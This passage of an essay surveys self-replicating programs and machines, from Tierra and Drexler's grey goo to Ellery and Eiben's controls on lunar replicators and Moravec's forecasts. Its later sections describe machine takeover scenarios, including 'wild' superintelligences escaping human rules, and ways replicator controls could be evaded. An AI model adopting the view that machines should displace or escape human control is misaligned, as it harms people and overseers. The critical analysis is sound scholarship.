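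Ray wrote neither the parasites nor the defences against them, so Tierra is good evidence that selection among copied programs can produce things their author did not plan. The parasites are also replicators in Dawkins's sense, although they don't do their own copying.

But many programs succeeded by getting smaller. The shortest one that could still copy itself without help had 22 instructions and took 146 steps to reproduce, compared with 839 for Ray's original. Short programs are also more likely to be copied without an error. Something similar happened on grids like von Neumann's, where descendants of the "evoloop", a self-copying loop of squares from the late 1990s, tended to shrink. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) reviews the work that followed the evoloop.

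Later researchers got complexity to increase by rewarding it. In Avida, a successor to Tierra, programs can earn extra computing time by doing logical operations on numbers. Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started populations from a program that could copy itself but could do none of these operations. The hardest operation, which checks two strings of binary digits for equality, evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned time, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. So a complicated ability can evolve if the steps towards it are useful, though in Avida the experimenters decided what counted as useful.

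Ray and the Avida researchers began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, mostly at Google, asked whether self-copying programs could arise from random code. They started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. In each round they paired strings, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program and split it back into two strings. As it ran, the program could overwrite bytes in either string. The researchers did not reward copying or any other behavior.

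In about 40 per cent of the runs, a string appeared within 16,000 rounds that copied itself over its partner, and its descendants soon took over the memory. This could happen even when the researchers introduced no random mutations, because the programs kept changing one another. In one very sparse programming language, no self-copying programs arose by chance, although the researchers could write them by hand.

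This is a better account of how copying could begin than von Neumann's, which assumed that somebody had already built the first machine. But the main language in the experiment has a single instruction that copies a byte from one place to another, so a self-copying program needs little more than a short loop around it. The computer also supplied energy and memory, which the programs didn't have to obtain for themselves. The experiment makes it more plausible that copying can start without a designer, at least where copying is easy. It doesn't make it likely that a useful program will arise by itself on a laptop, because ordinary operating systems don't splice random files together and run them.

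Software has not matched biological evolution either. Taylor and Dorin wrote in 2020 that no artificial system kept producing new things as evolution does, and that each had settled into a more or less stable state after a burst of activity. Researchers call the missing ability open-ended evolution, and they still disagree about what it requires. The self-copying programs of 2024 kept changing after they appeared, but their 64-byte strings limited what they could become.

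### How far physical machines have come

A physical machine needs parts to copy itself, and people have usually supplied them. In Homer Jacobson's model of 1958, a "parent" was two toy railway cars on a siding. One carried the instructions, while the other could detect passing cars and switch the points. Together they selected two suitable cars from the main track and steered them onto the next siding, where they formed a second pair. The pair did reproduce, but almost all the difficult work had gone into making the cars. Jacobson admitted that living things are complex assemblies of simple parts, while his models only joined parts that were already complex.

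In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed comparing such machines by how much their surroundings have to provide, including prefabricated parts, tools, energy and information. The less a machine needs from its surroundings, the more independent it is. Zuse started to build an automatic assembly machine as a first step, but gave up in 1974.

Progress towards machines that copy themselves has been modest. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four cubes, each with its own motor and electronics, that built another four-cube robot in about two and a half minutes. People had made the cubes and placed them within the robot's reach. At about the same time, Adrian Bowyer at the University of Bath started the RepRap project, which designed a 3D printer that could print many of its own plastic parts. Someone still had to buy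 the motors, metal rods and circuit boards and put the printer together.

In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported shaping clumps of frog cells like a letter C and putting them in a dish with loose cells. As the clumps swam, they swept the loose cells into piles, and some piles grew into new swimming clumps that did the same. This lasted only a few generations. The offspring were round, so the clumps were not replicators with respect to the C shape, which had made the parents good at gathering cells. All the cells came from frog embryos, so DNA had already directed most of the clumps' construction.

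*Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues, describes robots that grow by adding parts. The parts are bars that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at their ends. Separate bars crawled together and joined into a pyramid-shaped robot. The robot then picked up another bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots could also replace damaged bars. But this is growth and repair, not reproduction, and the robots did not make any of their bars.

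Other engineers have tried to reduce the number of different parts a machine needs. In 2017, Will Langford and colleagues proposed a set of 13 part types covering structure, flexible joints, electronics and movement. Alex Ellery's work on a factory on the Moon has concentrated on printing electric motors from lunar materials, which he considers a key obstacle. He sees no fundamental barrier to the whole plan. Taylor and Dorin agree that the barriers are mainly technical and economic. In 2020, they expected significant progress over several decades, and sooner for molecular machines than for large ones.

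As of 2026, nobody has demonstrated a machine that turns raw materials into a complete working copy of itself without human help. Printers can make frames, gears, simple circuits and some parts of motors. But no self-contained machine can also make the precise bearings, good batteries, sensors and computer chips that it would need. Chips are probably the hardest to make, because a chip factory needs extremely pure silicon, hundreds of chemicals and gases, and lithography machines to print circuit patterns. The most advanced lithography machines have more than 100,000 parts each, many of which contain chips.

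Industry as a whole makes all these things, including the machines that make them. This is Butler's society of machines that reproduce together, but people still mine, repair, transport and design at almost every stage. Automation can gradually reduce people's share of the work without anyone building a single machine that copies itself. But if even one essential job still needs people, the machines can carry on without them only until the spare parts run out.

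## Designed replicators and whether they would evolve

A factory on the Moon would have to make its own bearings and computer chips, but a machine working at the scale of molecules could use atoms as ready-made parts. Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable and never wear out, and ordinary chemicals supply them in abundance. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines, which he called assemblers, that would bond atoms or small groups of atoms together in a programmed order. He thought they could build almost any structure that chemistry allows, including more assemblers. The book introduced nanotechnology to the public, and much of its argument about change and competition comes from Dawkins.

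### Genes, memes and engineers

Drexler's second chapter explains Dawkins's idea of replicators and applies it to life and technology. Drexler treats designs as memes, which vary and compete as genes do. The main difference is that engineers can vary a design on purpose and reject most of the failures before anyone builds them.

Drexler thought engineers could reach designs that evolution can't, because a line of organisms has to survive every step of a change. All known cells make their proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes, and a cell that replaced half of this machinery with something stronger would die. Airlines, by contrast, didn't have to keep an aircraft in the air while mechanics replaced its propellers with jets. If Drexler is right, the fact that no diamond bacteria have evolved is only weak evidence that nobody could build them.

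This is a good argument about what evolution can't reach, but it doesn't show that engineers can reach it. Drexler offered the ribosome as proof that programmable molecular builders can exist, since it follows instructions on a strand of RNA. But ribosomes only join about twenty kinds of unit into chains that fold by themselves, and an assembler would have to do far more. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, expected design software to cope with the complexity of a small self-reproducing machine made of diamond-like material, but worried that no such machine might be possible. As of 2026, nobody has built such a machine.

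In his eleventh chapter, on the dangers of the technology, Drexler expected memes, developed by people and later by machines, to carry hardware beyond the limits of life. This is his most important claim for the idea of succession. In Dawkins's speculation of the same year, memes could spread through computers, but people still had to build the computers. Assemblers would remove this dependence on people if they could build computers and more assemblers from a stored design. The design would be the replicator in Dawkins's sense, while the assembler would be a replicator only in the engineers' sense, like von Neumann's machine.

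### Sixty-eight billion machines in ten hours

Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's estimate of how fast such a machine could copy itself. He counted the atoms in its arms, its tape of instructions, the tape reader and a simple computer, and got fewer than 150 million. To leave a margin for error, he assumed a billion. Fast enzymes can process almost a million molecules a second, so he supposed the machine would place a million atoms a second. At that rate, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

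If only the original machine made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours. But every copy makes copies too, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

If their atoms were mostly carbon, these 68.7 billion machines would together weigh about 1.4 milligrams, roughly as much as a mosquito. After 66 doublings, in a little over 18 hours, they would weigh more than a tonne. After 138 doublings, in less than two days, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler imagined the first machine floating in a bottle of chemicals, and pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before that.

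### Grey goo

Outside the bottle, the machines might feed on living things. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People in the field called this the grey goo problem. Freitas and Merkle name the physicist Freeman Dyson as one of the first scientists to voice a similar worry, in a 1972 lecture. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought the worry to a much larger public in 2000.

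Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He first ignored every limit except the supply of carbon. Under that assumption, a machine of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds could turn all the carbon in living things into machines in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. He then added the other limits one at a time.

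Raw materials are the most obvious limit. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, while the Earth's crust is about 0.03 per cent carbon and offers little energy. Machines made mostly of carbon would therefore need the material in living things. They would compete directly with DNA-based life by eating it, whereas clay and RNA had little to compete over.

Living matter contains too little of some other elements for fast copying. The designs Freitas examined were 4 to 8 per cent sulphur, but the human body is only about 0.2 per cent sulphur, so the shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower. At that slowest rate, Drexler's 36 doublings would take 17 days rather than ten hours. A better design might need less sulphur, so this limit may be temporary.

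Distance would also limit how fast the machines spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would take more than three weeks to cover the Earth from one place, but only about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced places. Distance would therefore slow an accident much more than a planned attack, which could start from many places at once.

The limits set by energy and heat are harder to overcome. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. Burning a kilogram of wood yields 19 megajoules, so each kilogram of machines would need the energy of more than five kilograms of wood. He doubted that living matter holds enough chemical energy to turn all its carbon into machines.

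All this heat has to escape into space, or the Earth warms up. The machines can build no faster than

kilograms per second = extra heat the Earth can shed ÷ heat released per kilogram

On Freitas's assumptions, 4°C of warming would let the Earth shed about 10¹⁶ extra watts, around 500 times the power humanity uses. If the machines used that much power and needed 100 megajoules per kilogram, they could process 100 million kilograms a second. The Earth has about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so processing all of it would take about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which Freitas put at about 20 months.

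Once the machines reach this limit, they can add only a fixed amount each day, so their growth becomes steady instead of exponential and each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. If they let the average temperature reach 27°C, they would hit the limit at only about 0.001 per cent of the mass of living matter. The 17 or so doublings needed to match that mass would then take about seven months.

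Freitas concluded that people monitoring for grey goo would detect it early enough to fight it, because machines that replicated quickly would give off detectable heat. He also thought grey goo was highly unlikely to arise by accident, since a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would be very difficult to design.

The argument from heat depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, and machines that efficient could finish in about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and pointed out that natural enzymes have been evolving towards efficiency for billions of years.

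Slow machines might also escape notice if people looked only for heat. On Freitas's assumptions, machines that consumed 1 per cent of living matter a year would warm the Earth by less than a tenth of a degree. But plant growth might replace what they consumed, because he estimated that plants could regrow between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year.

Freitas also considered machines that float in the air, build themselves from its gases and block out the sunlight. Such a machine would have to be made from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, and Hal Finney (2000), commenting on a mailing list, questioned whether anyone could build one that way. Another objection in the discussion was that even if every detail of Freitas's paper were true, it wouldn't show a safe path to nanotechnology, because ordinary weapons built with the new methods would arrive first. Grey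 goo would also have to be stopped once it was detected, and Freitas and Merkle thought that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop.

### Growth without evolution

Designed replicators are self-reproducing systems that engineers have planned. People often merge the claim that they could outgrow living things with the claim that they would evolve. Grey goo could outgrow living things without evolving. If every machine followed the same unchanging instructions, the last one would be no cleverer than the first, and the world would be left with whatever the designers had put into the machines. In Tierra, programs evolved inside a block of computer memory but displaced nothing outside it.

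Some writers assumed that competition between machines would be enough to make them evolve. Perry Metzger claimed that selection pressure exists wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) by asking how much selection pressure there would be.

Yudkowsky used the selection term of the Price equation, which is the covariance between a trait and the number of offspring. It depends on how much individuals differ and how closely the trait and the number of offspring are correlated. If all the machines are nearly identical, the covariance is close to zero, so selection barely changes the average trait, even if the machines compete intensely.

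The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, had recommended encrypting the instructions so that changing a single binary digit would scramble all of them. A machine with altered instructions would then almost certainly fail to build anything. Mistakes in assembly wouldn't matter much either, since they wouldn't change the instructions.

Yudkowsky allowed one exception. A robot arm might fail to pick up a certain atom, so that the arm it builds lacks this atom and fails in the same way. The fault would pass from machine to machine although the instructions stayed the same. He compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. In his example, the fault happens to save a hundred-thousandth of a second in every 1,000 seconds of copying. The faulty machines would then need 100 million rounds of copying, or more than 3,000 years,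 to double in number relative to the others.

By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Machines that doubled in number each generation would run out of atoms long before that. Starting from one machine of a billion atoms, 105 doublings would use up all the carbon in living things, and 236 would use up all the atoms in the visible universe, about 10⁸⁰. Selection could continue only if many machines kept dying and making room for new ones, but machines made of diamond might last a very long time. Yudkowsky thought that grey goo might consume the Earth and then produce less than one new generation before the Sun died.

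Yudkowsky concluded that complex adaptations need a lot of variation, accurate inheritance and frequent births, all sustained over many generations. He denied that companies evolve in this sense, although they compete, because a new company may not resemble its parent for long.

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* is right that competition alone is not enough to produce complex adaptations. But, as a reader pointed out in a comment, a mutation can do harm without producing one. Suppose careless engineers build machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one machine loses the instructions for this circuit and its offspring inherit the loss, they could multiply without limit. This needs only one mutation, so it could happen within a few doublings.

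### How many errors get through

Whether such a mutation ever occurs depends on the accuracy of copying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine's instructions contain a billion binary digits, and that copying lets through one undetected error in every 10²⁰ digits. The chance that a given copy contains a new error is

10⁹ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁻¹¹

Over the 68.7 billion copies in Drexler's example, this comes to an average of about 0.7 altered machines, so the chance of no errors is about one half. Including machines that inherit an error raises the average to about 12. But most of that average comes from unlikely early errors, which would pass to a large share of the final population.

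Engineers could reduce these numbers with very little extra storage and computation. They could calculate a 64-bit check value from the instructions and store it alongside them, and each new machine could repeat the calculation before starting work. A random error would pass this test about once in 2⁶⁴ (1.8 × 10¹⁹) cases. The average number of new errors among the 68.7 billion machines would fall from 0.7 to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

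The more machines there are, the stronger the check needs to be. If the machines used up all the carbon in living things, there would be about 5 × 10³¹ of them, and around 27 errors would get past a 64-digit check. A 128-digit check would reduce this to far less than one. No fixed error rate is safe for every population size, but a longer check adds very little to a billion digits of instructions.

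This calculation is weak because it assumes that errors are random and independent. Every machine could share the same design fault, or someone could change the instructions and the check value together. A worn-out checker might also accept damaged instructions, but that machine's offspring would still get working checkers unless the damage was in the instructions for building the checker.

### When builders want variation

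Error checks prevent evolution only if builders choose to use them. A company might let its machines vary so they could adapt to new materials or climates. An attacker might want machines that could adapt to people's defences against them. If even one group released machines that could evolve, exact copying in everyone else's machines wouldn't stop those machines from evolving.

Competing builders have little reason to drop the checks to save money, since 64 digits in a billion cost almost nothing. They have more reason to want improvements, but they can get these without relying on copying errors. Yudkowsky described how people introduce complicated, intelligently designed "mutations" into companies, and bankruptcy then removes some of the failures. Builders could improve self-reproducing machines in the same way, by releasing new versions and letting users keep the best. The machines might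 then change a great deal even if each one copied itself perfectly.

This fits Drexler's prediction about memes better than random mutation does. The design is what changes and spreads, and if machines did the designing, it could go on changing without people. But most of the improvement would then come from the designers' intelligence, and selection would only filter their designs. The outcome would depend on what the designers wanted and which versions others chose to keep, so we couldn't predict it from the fact that the machines copy themselves.

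### Drexler's correction

Drexler later argued that sensible nanotechnology needs no free-living replicators, meaning self-reproducing machines that can survive in nature. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturing systems need not be able to move, use natural resources or mutate step by step. They thought society should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating machine, and that new weapons were a more pressing concern. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

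He had already described safer arrangements. In one design that Freitas and Merkle discuss, the machines multiply in a special chemical bath until the chemicals run out or a new chemical signals them to stop. People can then reprogram them to make something else. The machines couldn't copy themselves in a forest because they need the chemicals in the bath.

Drexler also designed a factory in which small machines make small blocks and larger machines join them in stages until the product is finished. Freitas and Merkle quote him explaining that if each stage joined a thousand pieces, only ten stages would separate molecules from cars. No machine in the factory needs to build a copy of itself. In a fictional scene from the Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology*, the Red Cross sends a factory two copies of the instructions for emergency equipment, and a worker checks them before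 the factory builds anything. Because the instructions come from outside, the products have no line of descent.

Drexler complained that people had misread his 1986 book, and to some extent they had. His growth example takes place in a bottle, and the passage on grey goo was a warning about accidents, not a plan for manufacturing. According to a review of his 2013 book *Radical Abundance* on the website Fourmilab, the popular media were soon full of speculation about robots in the bloodstream and self-copying assemblers mining the asteroids. But self-copying assemblers were central to the 1986 book, and Drexler did write that artificial organisms could beat real ones, so readers who worried about this had understood him correctly.

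His correction also allows for exponential growth, because factories could still build more factories. But as long as people controlled the plans and the chemicals, the factories would be more like the cart than the motor car in Tyler's comparison. They could replace living things only if someone deliberately gave them the features that the later designs leave out.

### Keeping machines on the Moon from evolving

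A lunar factory that copied itself would need some of this independence, since it would have to find most of its own materials. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* considers how to stop such machines from multiplying out of control or evolving. It was written by Alex Ellery, the engineer working on printed motors for the Moon, and A. E. Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam who studies the evolution of robots. In their example, each machine makes two more in every generation, so the population triples each time and reaches about 1.6 million after 13 generations.

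To keep the machines from evolving, they would protect the stored instructions with error-correcting codes. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at a given digit, a majority of five copies will be wrong with a probability of about

10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

because at least three have to fail together and there are ten ways to choose three copies from five. More efficient codes add a smaller number of check digits, and engineers can put one code inside another to make errors as rare as they like, though this takes more memory.

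Ellery and Eiben say that spacecraft routinely achieve an error rate of one in 10⁹ digits, and that one in 10¹⁵ would be desirable for a million machines. If the instructions had a billion digits, as in the earlier example, the lower rate would still produce one or two altered machines in a population of 1.6 million. At the routine rate, each copy would contain one error on average.

They also suggest a limit on the number of generations, modelled on the way many animal cells stop dividing after a certain number of divisions. In Dawkins's terms, this would turn the instructions from a germ-line replicator into a dead-end one. The generation counter would have to be especially well protected, because a machine that lost it could have unlimited descendants.

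Other measures would limit what the machines can learn. Their control circuits would have fixed connections, and they could receive messages but not send any to one another. Fixed connections are awkward in practice, because printed circuits come out slightly different and need some adjustment to work properly.

Ellery and Eiben would also make the machines depend on supplies that people control. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the machines would need salt from Earth to process their materials. Without it they could not make silicone, clear glass or certain motor magnets. A central depot on the Moon would control the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid metals. People could stop the machines from multiplying by cutting off either supply. Salt would not work as a control on Mars, and a central depot would become a bottleneck as the number of machines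 grew.

The strictest option would be to build every machine in one central factory, but they reject it as impractical because it would lose most of the advantage of self-reproduction. Eiben's proposed EvoSphere system uses a central factory to try to keep control of reproduction while deliberately allowing variation. Robots' plans can mix and vary freely, but only one "birth clinic" can turn the plans into robots. Closing the clinic would stop evolution, although the existing robots would keep running.

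Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could fully control machines that learn or evolve, and they warn that "partial control is no control". This is too pessimistic if the safeguards fail independently, since a runaway line of machines would have to get past all of them. But cutting off the salt would give a huge advantage to any machine that could do without it, so the supply controls are reliable only if the error checks have already kept the machines from varying much.

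## How early writers on AI used the idea

Ellery and Eiben want to stop machines from evolving, but decades earlier some researchers were trying to make it happen. In September 1987 the computer scientist Christopher Langton brought many of them to Los Alamos National Laboratory for the first workshop on artificial life. The proceedings include a chapter by Dawkins on why some things evolve more easily than others, and one by Hans Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, predicting that human culture would displace genes.

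### Two papers at Los Alamos

Dawkins's chapter "The Evolution of Evolvability" is about a computer program he had written to go with *The Blind Watchmaker*. Bullock explains how it works in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*. The program shows nine line drawings, which Dawkins called biomorphs, and the user picks one. It then draws nine variants of that biomorph by making small random changes to a short list of numbers that act as genes, and the user picks again. The numbers control how a line branches. Because the same rule applies to every branch, changing one number can alter the whole figure. Within a few rounds the user can have something that looks like an insect or a tree.

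Evolvability is the tendency of a population to tolerate small changes and eventually benefit from them. Most random changes to an ordinary computer program break it, whereas animals differ from their parents in many ways and usually survive. Some shapes never appeared, however long Dawkins bred his first biomorphs. When he added genes that repeated a shape along the body, as in a centipede, many new forms became possible. He suggested that real evolution had occasionally made similar changes to the way bodies grow, and that the lineages with more evolvable bodies then diversified the most.

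This chapter is about how living things evolve, not about machines replacing people, and a person does all the selecting in Dawkins's program. But it adds a condition that the argument for succession often leaves out. A machine that copies itself accurately and competes well may still not evolve far if almost every change to its instructions is fatal.

Bullock also suggests that people in computing found Dawkins's ideas so easy to use because Dawkins often explained natural selection as an algorithm, a list of steps that anyone or anything can carry out. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, for example, a program starts with random letters and spaces, copies them with errors, keeps the copy closest to a 28-character line from *Hamlet* and repeats. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible strings of that length, yet the program finds the right one within a few dozen rounds. Unlike natural selection, it has a target.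 An algorithm like this can run on a computer as well as in a pond, because its steps don't refer to food, fighting or mates. People can therefore apply it easily to machines, but they can also easily forget that machines need materials and energy.

Moravec wrote the chapter "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway" (1989) for specialists. In *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, Tyler describes its theme as the similarity between past genetic takeovers and the one that human culture will probably bring about. Moravec had already made the same argument to general readers in *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, October 1988).

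### The argument of *Mind Children*

Moravec's case comes down to four premises:

1. People inherit genes, but also a growing body of information stored outside genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers.
2. This culture still depends on living people, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year.
3. Machines will eventually know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
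4. Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people or their genes.

At that point, Moravec wrote, "the new genetic takeover will be complete" and our DNA "will find itself out of a job".

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second was plausible in 1988 and has become more so, but it mixes two kinds of work. A computer that stores a library's catalogue helps to preserve culture but does nothing to produce the next computer. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which also fills a gap in Dawkins's speculation of 1986. Dawkins's memes still needed brains or things that people had made, whereas Moravec said that memes could persist without people in machines that build other machines.

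If the third premise is true, the fourth follows fairly easily, but it doesn't follow that people would die out. People could lose their jobs and still have food, and if Cairns-Smith was right, clay lost its place in living things but is still abundant. Moravec needed a further argument that machines would compete with people for the same resources, which he gave in his later accounts of what robots would do in space.

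Moravec also had a more personal complaint, that our genes usually survive in our children and other relatives but most of what we have learned dies with us. He thought of people as half biology and half culture, and wanted to free the culture from the biology. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review in *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) reports that Moravec once said he had "no loyalty to DNA".

His proposed remedy was to move minds into computers. In one version, a robot surgeon works on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon measures a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the layer and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind runs on a machine.

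Moravec wanted to store copies of a mind that runs as a program in several places, some of them away from the Earth, as insurance against death. That would make the mind a replicator in Dawkins's sense, since each copy could be the source of more copies. Ordinary minds are not replicators, because nobody can copy a whole one. If minds could be copied, and some arranged to have themselves copied more than others, selection could act on minds directly. This assumes that a program can do everything a brain does, which is controversial, and Leithauser thought Moravec had been unwise to pass over the controversy.

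### Where Moravec got the idea

Moravec drew on Cairns-Smith for the idea of an older hereditary material making its own replacement. He took the title of his Los Alamos chapter from Cairns-Smith's book, and Tyler notes that Moravec discussed the clay theory on pages 3 and 4 of *Mind Children*, just before describing the change now under way.

Moravec also drew on Dawkins, but less heavily. At the end of *Mind Children* he credits Dawkins with the metaphor of the blind watchmaker. He agrees that a process without foresight made us, but adds that we now have partial sight and can guide the watchmaker's hand. This departs from Dawkins's argument, because if people or machines can foresee where they are going, they will improve their designs mainly by planning, and natural selection will matter less. Moravec had also encountered the idea of the replicator second-hand by 1986. His *Publications*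 lists an October 1986 review of Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which explains Dawkins's idea in its second chapter.

Moravec's expectation about machines predates both borrowings. According to a library's summary of *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec 1977), he was already predicting that technological evolution would outpace biological evolution and that computers would surpass human intelligence. He wrote that essay five years before *Genetic Takeover* appeared, so Cairns-Smith gave him a precedent and a good name for the process, but probably not the conclusion.

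Dawkins suggested in 1986 that human culture might bring about a modern genetic takeover, so Tyler is too generous in crediting Moravec with being the first to suggest it, in 1988. Moravec was the first to turn the speculation into a forecast with dates. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", also mentioned Cairns-Smith's work in this connection.

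### Moravec's dates

Moravec based his forecasts on computer power. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he programmed a robot to cross a room using a camera. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four, but took five hours to travel 90 feet. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec argued that existing computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing. Colleagues thought the computers lacked only the right programs.

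Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, traced how his predictions had changed:

| When he made the forecast | What would match human performance | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Millions of linked microprocessors, in a crash program | In as little as 10 years |
| Later updates | A computer costing millions of dollars | In 20 years |
| 1988 | A $10,000 personal computer | In 40 years, about 2028 |
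| 1998 | A $1,000 computer | In 40 years, about 2038 |

Most of the ten-year difference between the last two forecasts, 2028 and 2038, comes from choosing a cheaper computer. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a dollar bought a trillion times as much computation as it had at the start of the century. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so the amount had doubled roughly every 2.2 years. At that rate, a computer becomes ten times cheaper in a little over seven years.

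The same rate helps explain his confidence. He judged that the largest supercomputers of 1988 matched the one-gram brain of a mouse. If the computing power needed grows in proportion to brain weight, a 1,400-gram human brain requires 1,400 times as much, or between ten and eleven doublings. Supercomputers would then match the human brain in about 23 years, and cheap computers some time later.

Moravec's forecast for hardware held up well. In *Mind Children* he estimated that the human brain performs about ten trillion calculations a second, and by 2026 a graphics processor costing a few thousand dollars could do more than that. But the forecast supports only part of his third premise. It suggests when machines might think as well as people, but he had no similar graph for when they might mine their own metals and make their own chips.

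### What changed in *Robot*

Moravec's second book, *Robot*, came out in November 1998. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes an earlier draft, *The Age of Mind*, which another publisher had planned to release in 1994. That draft already described four generations of robots and the eventual retirement of humanity.

In *Robot*, each generation of robots lasts about a decade. The first has a lizard's sense of space, the second a mouse's ability to adapt, the third a monkey's imagination and the fourth human reasoning. Platt explains in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, that a second-generation robot tries different ways of doing a job and keeps statistics on which works best. A third-generation robot can first try them out in an internal model of the world. A robot can send whatever it learns to all the others, so nobody has to teach each one separately.

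Moravec matched each generation of robots to an animal by the size of the animal's brain. Our ancestors took about 300 million years to go from something as complex as an insect to something like a lizard, another 150 million to reach the mouse stage, 70 million to reach the monkey stage and 50 million to become human. That is 570 million years, compared with 40 years for the robots, so the robots would evolve about 14 million times faster. But the two processes differ, because engineers choose which designs to try and can copy what animals already do. Moravec himself suspected that his schedule was too ambitious in the short run and too conservative in the long run.

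He was right to be wary about the short term. In 1998 he expected small home vacuum robots by 2005, and they arrived on time, but the multipurpose "universal" robots he expected by 2010 did not.

In *Robot*, Moravec predicted that robots would displace humans from essential roles and could then "displace us from existence" rather quickly. He called robots our progeny and said we should bow out when we can no longer contribute. But he thought we could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, supported by "tame" superintelligences. The long-term future would belong to "wild" ones, which no human rules would constrain.

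### From house-cleaning to wildlife

In Moravec's scenario, the takeover begins with what people choose to buy. He told Platt that they would buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that talks like a person and seems to care about them. Companies would automate their assembly lines, then their accounts and designs, and finally their management. By about 2040, robots would be able to do every job at least as well as people. Governments would tax the companies and pay everyone a pension from birth.

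During this stage robots spread as wheat does, because people want them. Their designs are replicators in Dawkins's sense, but people choose between them and pay for every copy. The law would also require automated companies to be obedient and pay taxes. When Platt asked what would happen if they looked for loopholes, Moravec suggested law-abiding companies could suppress the rogues, and antitrust rules could split up any company that became too large. Platt objected that these were rules for companies that had broken the first set of rules. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said everything would depend on how people created it.

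In Moravec's scenario, selection takes over only in the next stage. Companies move some of their work to the asteroids, where minerals are plentiful and there are no regulations. A small colony of robots uses local ores and sunlight to build whatever it needs, including more robots. Then one of the parent companies goes bankrupt, and its research division keeps operating in space without it. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

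He expected the wild machines to compete for matter and energy but rarely fight, because fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces". They would do better by thinking more with less material, so they would become smaller and smarter. Eventually they would want the Earth as well, and he didn't think humanity would last long after that.

This is the part of Moravec's forecast that uses natural selection, and it includes the competition for resources that his argument in *Mind Children* lacked. It is also the most speculative part. The bankrupt division would have to make everything it needs, including computer chips, without supplies from Earth. Its machines would also have to evolve, but bankruptcy would remove only the supervisors, not any error checks the builders had put in.

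### Farmer and Belin's forecast

The physicist Doyne Farmer of Los Alamos and the lawyer Alletta Belin made a similar forecast for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked where science might lead in fifty to a hundred years. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) wrote that a new class of organisms would probably emerge in that time. People would design the first ones, but these would reproduce and evolve into something else.

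Farmer and Belin's paper is more careful than Moravec's books about what would count as alive. They listed eight properties of living things, including self-reproduction, a stored description of oneself, a metabolism and the ability to evolve, and tested computer viruses against the list. A computer virus copies itself, stores its own description and uses its host's electricity for its metabolism, as a biological virus uses a cell's metabolism. It fails, or nearly fails, on only two counts, because a small change usually destroys it and programmers make most of the improvements. Farmer and Belin thought the central problem in their field was probably how to make self-reproducing patterns robust enough to evolve into something more complex.

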